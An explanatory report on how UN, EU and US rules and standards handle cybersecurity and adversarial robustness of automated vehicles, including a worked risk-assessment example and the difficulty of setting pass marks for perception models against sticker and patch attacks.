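The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. One is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose whether to put into law.

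The binding version was not yet in force in December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gave countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

Both versions require a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They mention cybersecurity only in general terms. The comparison with a human could still be demanding for perception models, because a careful driver would recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it. Manufacturers must also show that their tests cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Researchers have been publishing sticker attacks since 2017, so an authority could well consider them foreseeable.

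The new rules also allow one company to build a robotaxi and another to operate it. This exposes a gap in Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers but not from customers such as operators. If attackers broke into an operator's systems, they could send the cars unauthorised requests. In April 2026, Britain proposed that manufacturers should identify these risks and tell operators what security their workstations need.

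### From a threat to a requirement

Regulation 155 sets out what manufacturers must achieve but does not prescribe the engineering method. Most manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the standard and the regulation match closely.

For a car that receives traffic-light messages from a roadside unit, the method might go like this:

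1. **Choose what to protect.** Here it is the authenticity of the traffic-light message.
2. **Rate the damage.** A false green light could send the car into crossing traffic, so the impact is "severe", the highest of four levels.
3. **Rate the attack.** If the car does not check signatures, anyone with a cheap radio can forge a message. This takes little time, skill or equipment, so the feasibility is "high".
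4. **Combine the two ratings.** A severe impact and a high feasibility give a risk of 5 out of 5.
5. **Decide what to do.** The company can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. Here it decides to reduce it.
6. **Write requirements.** The car must verify each signature as IEEE 1609.2 sets out, check the sender's permissions and reject old messages.
7. **Test them.** Engineers send forged, expired and replayed messages, and the car must reject them all.

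With these checks in place, an attacker would need to steal or break a key, so the attack's feasibility rating falls. The company has to revisit that rating when circumstances change. A team that rated breaking P-256 as practically impossible in 2025 should now reassess that rating.

The first five steps work just as well for a sticker on a stop sign. The damage is severe, and the attack needs only a printer if the attacker can find a pattern that works on that car. Step 6 is difficult because "The model must resist stickers" cannot be tested until someone decides how large the stickers can be, how much the attacker knows about the model and how often the model may fail.

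### Standards for AI components

In a 2021 report for the Joint Research Centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Dede and colleagues recommended regular security checks of AI models and data throughout a vehicle's life. Regulations 155 and 156 had only just come into force at the time. ISO/SAE 21434 followed later that year, but it was written for vehicle electronics in general.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with the safety of AI in road vehicles. It asks developers to:

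- work out what each AI component must do for the whole vehicle to be safe, and turn this into measurable requirements
- specify the training and test data, and check that they cover the conditions in which the car will drive
- analyse how the component could fail, and test it
- write a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable
- keep monitoring the component once it is in use

A developer could use this process to set a target for accuracy under attack, but the document does not supply one. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement to publish than a full ISO standard, and it is not binding in itself.

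### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles under type approval. Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older laws, including the EU's main vehicle regulations, from most of the Act. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. It could do this in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles. "Take into account" gives the Commission wide discretion, and carmakers have no duty under Article 15 until the Commission acts.

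The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components in the management of road traffic. Once the rules for those uses apply, Article 15 could cover a model that controls traffic lights but not one that drives a robotaxi.

### The United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, without prior government approval. None of those standards covers cybersecurity, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 restricts connected-vehicle and automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027, but it doesn't regulate how secure the software is.

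Federal policy on driverless cars has focused on removing regulatory obstacles. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes faster exemptions for vehicles that do not meet existing standards, and proposals to drop rules that serve no purpose without a driver, such as those on windscreen wipers. The document lists no work on cybersecurity.

Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. The agency can also seek a recall if a security flaw makes a vehicle unsafe, as happened with the Jeep.

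In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. In June, the United States voted for the UN template. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the template, or explain in writing why it cannot.

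States decide whether driverless services may operate. California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles, and another from its utilities regulator to carry paying passengers. Under rules from 2018, a manufacturer applying to deploy driverless cars must certify that the cars can detect and respond to cyberattacks and false commands, in line with industry best practice. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. The company certifies, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and come to a safe stop if the system fails. Neither state tests cars against altered signs.

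### Pass marks for cryptography and perception

Cryptography has named algorithms and clear tests, while the robustness of perception models has very few agreed measures. The legal texts mostly bear this out, with some exceptions:

| | Cryptography | Perception under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Named method | Yes, in technical standards such as IEEE 1609.2, but not in Regulation 155 | None required |
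| Test | Send a forged message | Measure accuracy under an attack that the tester chooses |
| Pass mark | The car rejects the message | None in the main vehicle rules |

Regulations set some minimum requirements for perception in ordinary conditions. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car that uses the system at up to 60 km/h to detect vehicles at least 46 metres ahead. This requirement does not apply to detecting a vehicle with an adversarial patch on it.

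Standards also exist for testing robustness. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the reading list of a UN working group on AI in vehicles, which includes some of these standards from IEEE. They can help a developer run a test, but they do not specify what result is good enough for a car.

The same group may produce the first UN vehicle document to address the problem by name. Its draft list of AI risks includes "adversarial input manipulation", and in June 2026 France asked to keep it. The document will not be binding, and GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* shows that the group has asked for until June 2027 to finish it. The proposal that led to the group, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, said that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI.

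Setting a pass mark will be hard, particularly in the United States, where the law requires safety standards to be objective. The simplest objective test would use the same set of printed patches for every car, but manufacturers could pass it by training their models on those patches. It would be better to design new patches for each model, but then every car would face a different test, and the result would depend on the tester's skill and computing budget. A regulator could instead specify the attack method, the patch size and the computing time. Manufacturers would then have to give the tester access to their models' weights, and the regulator would have to update the method as attacks improved.
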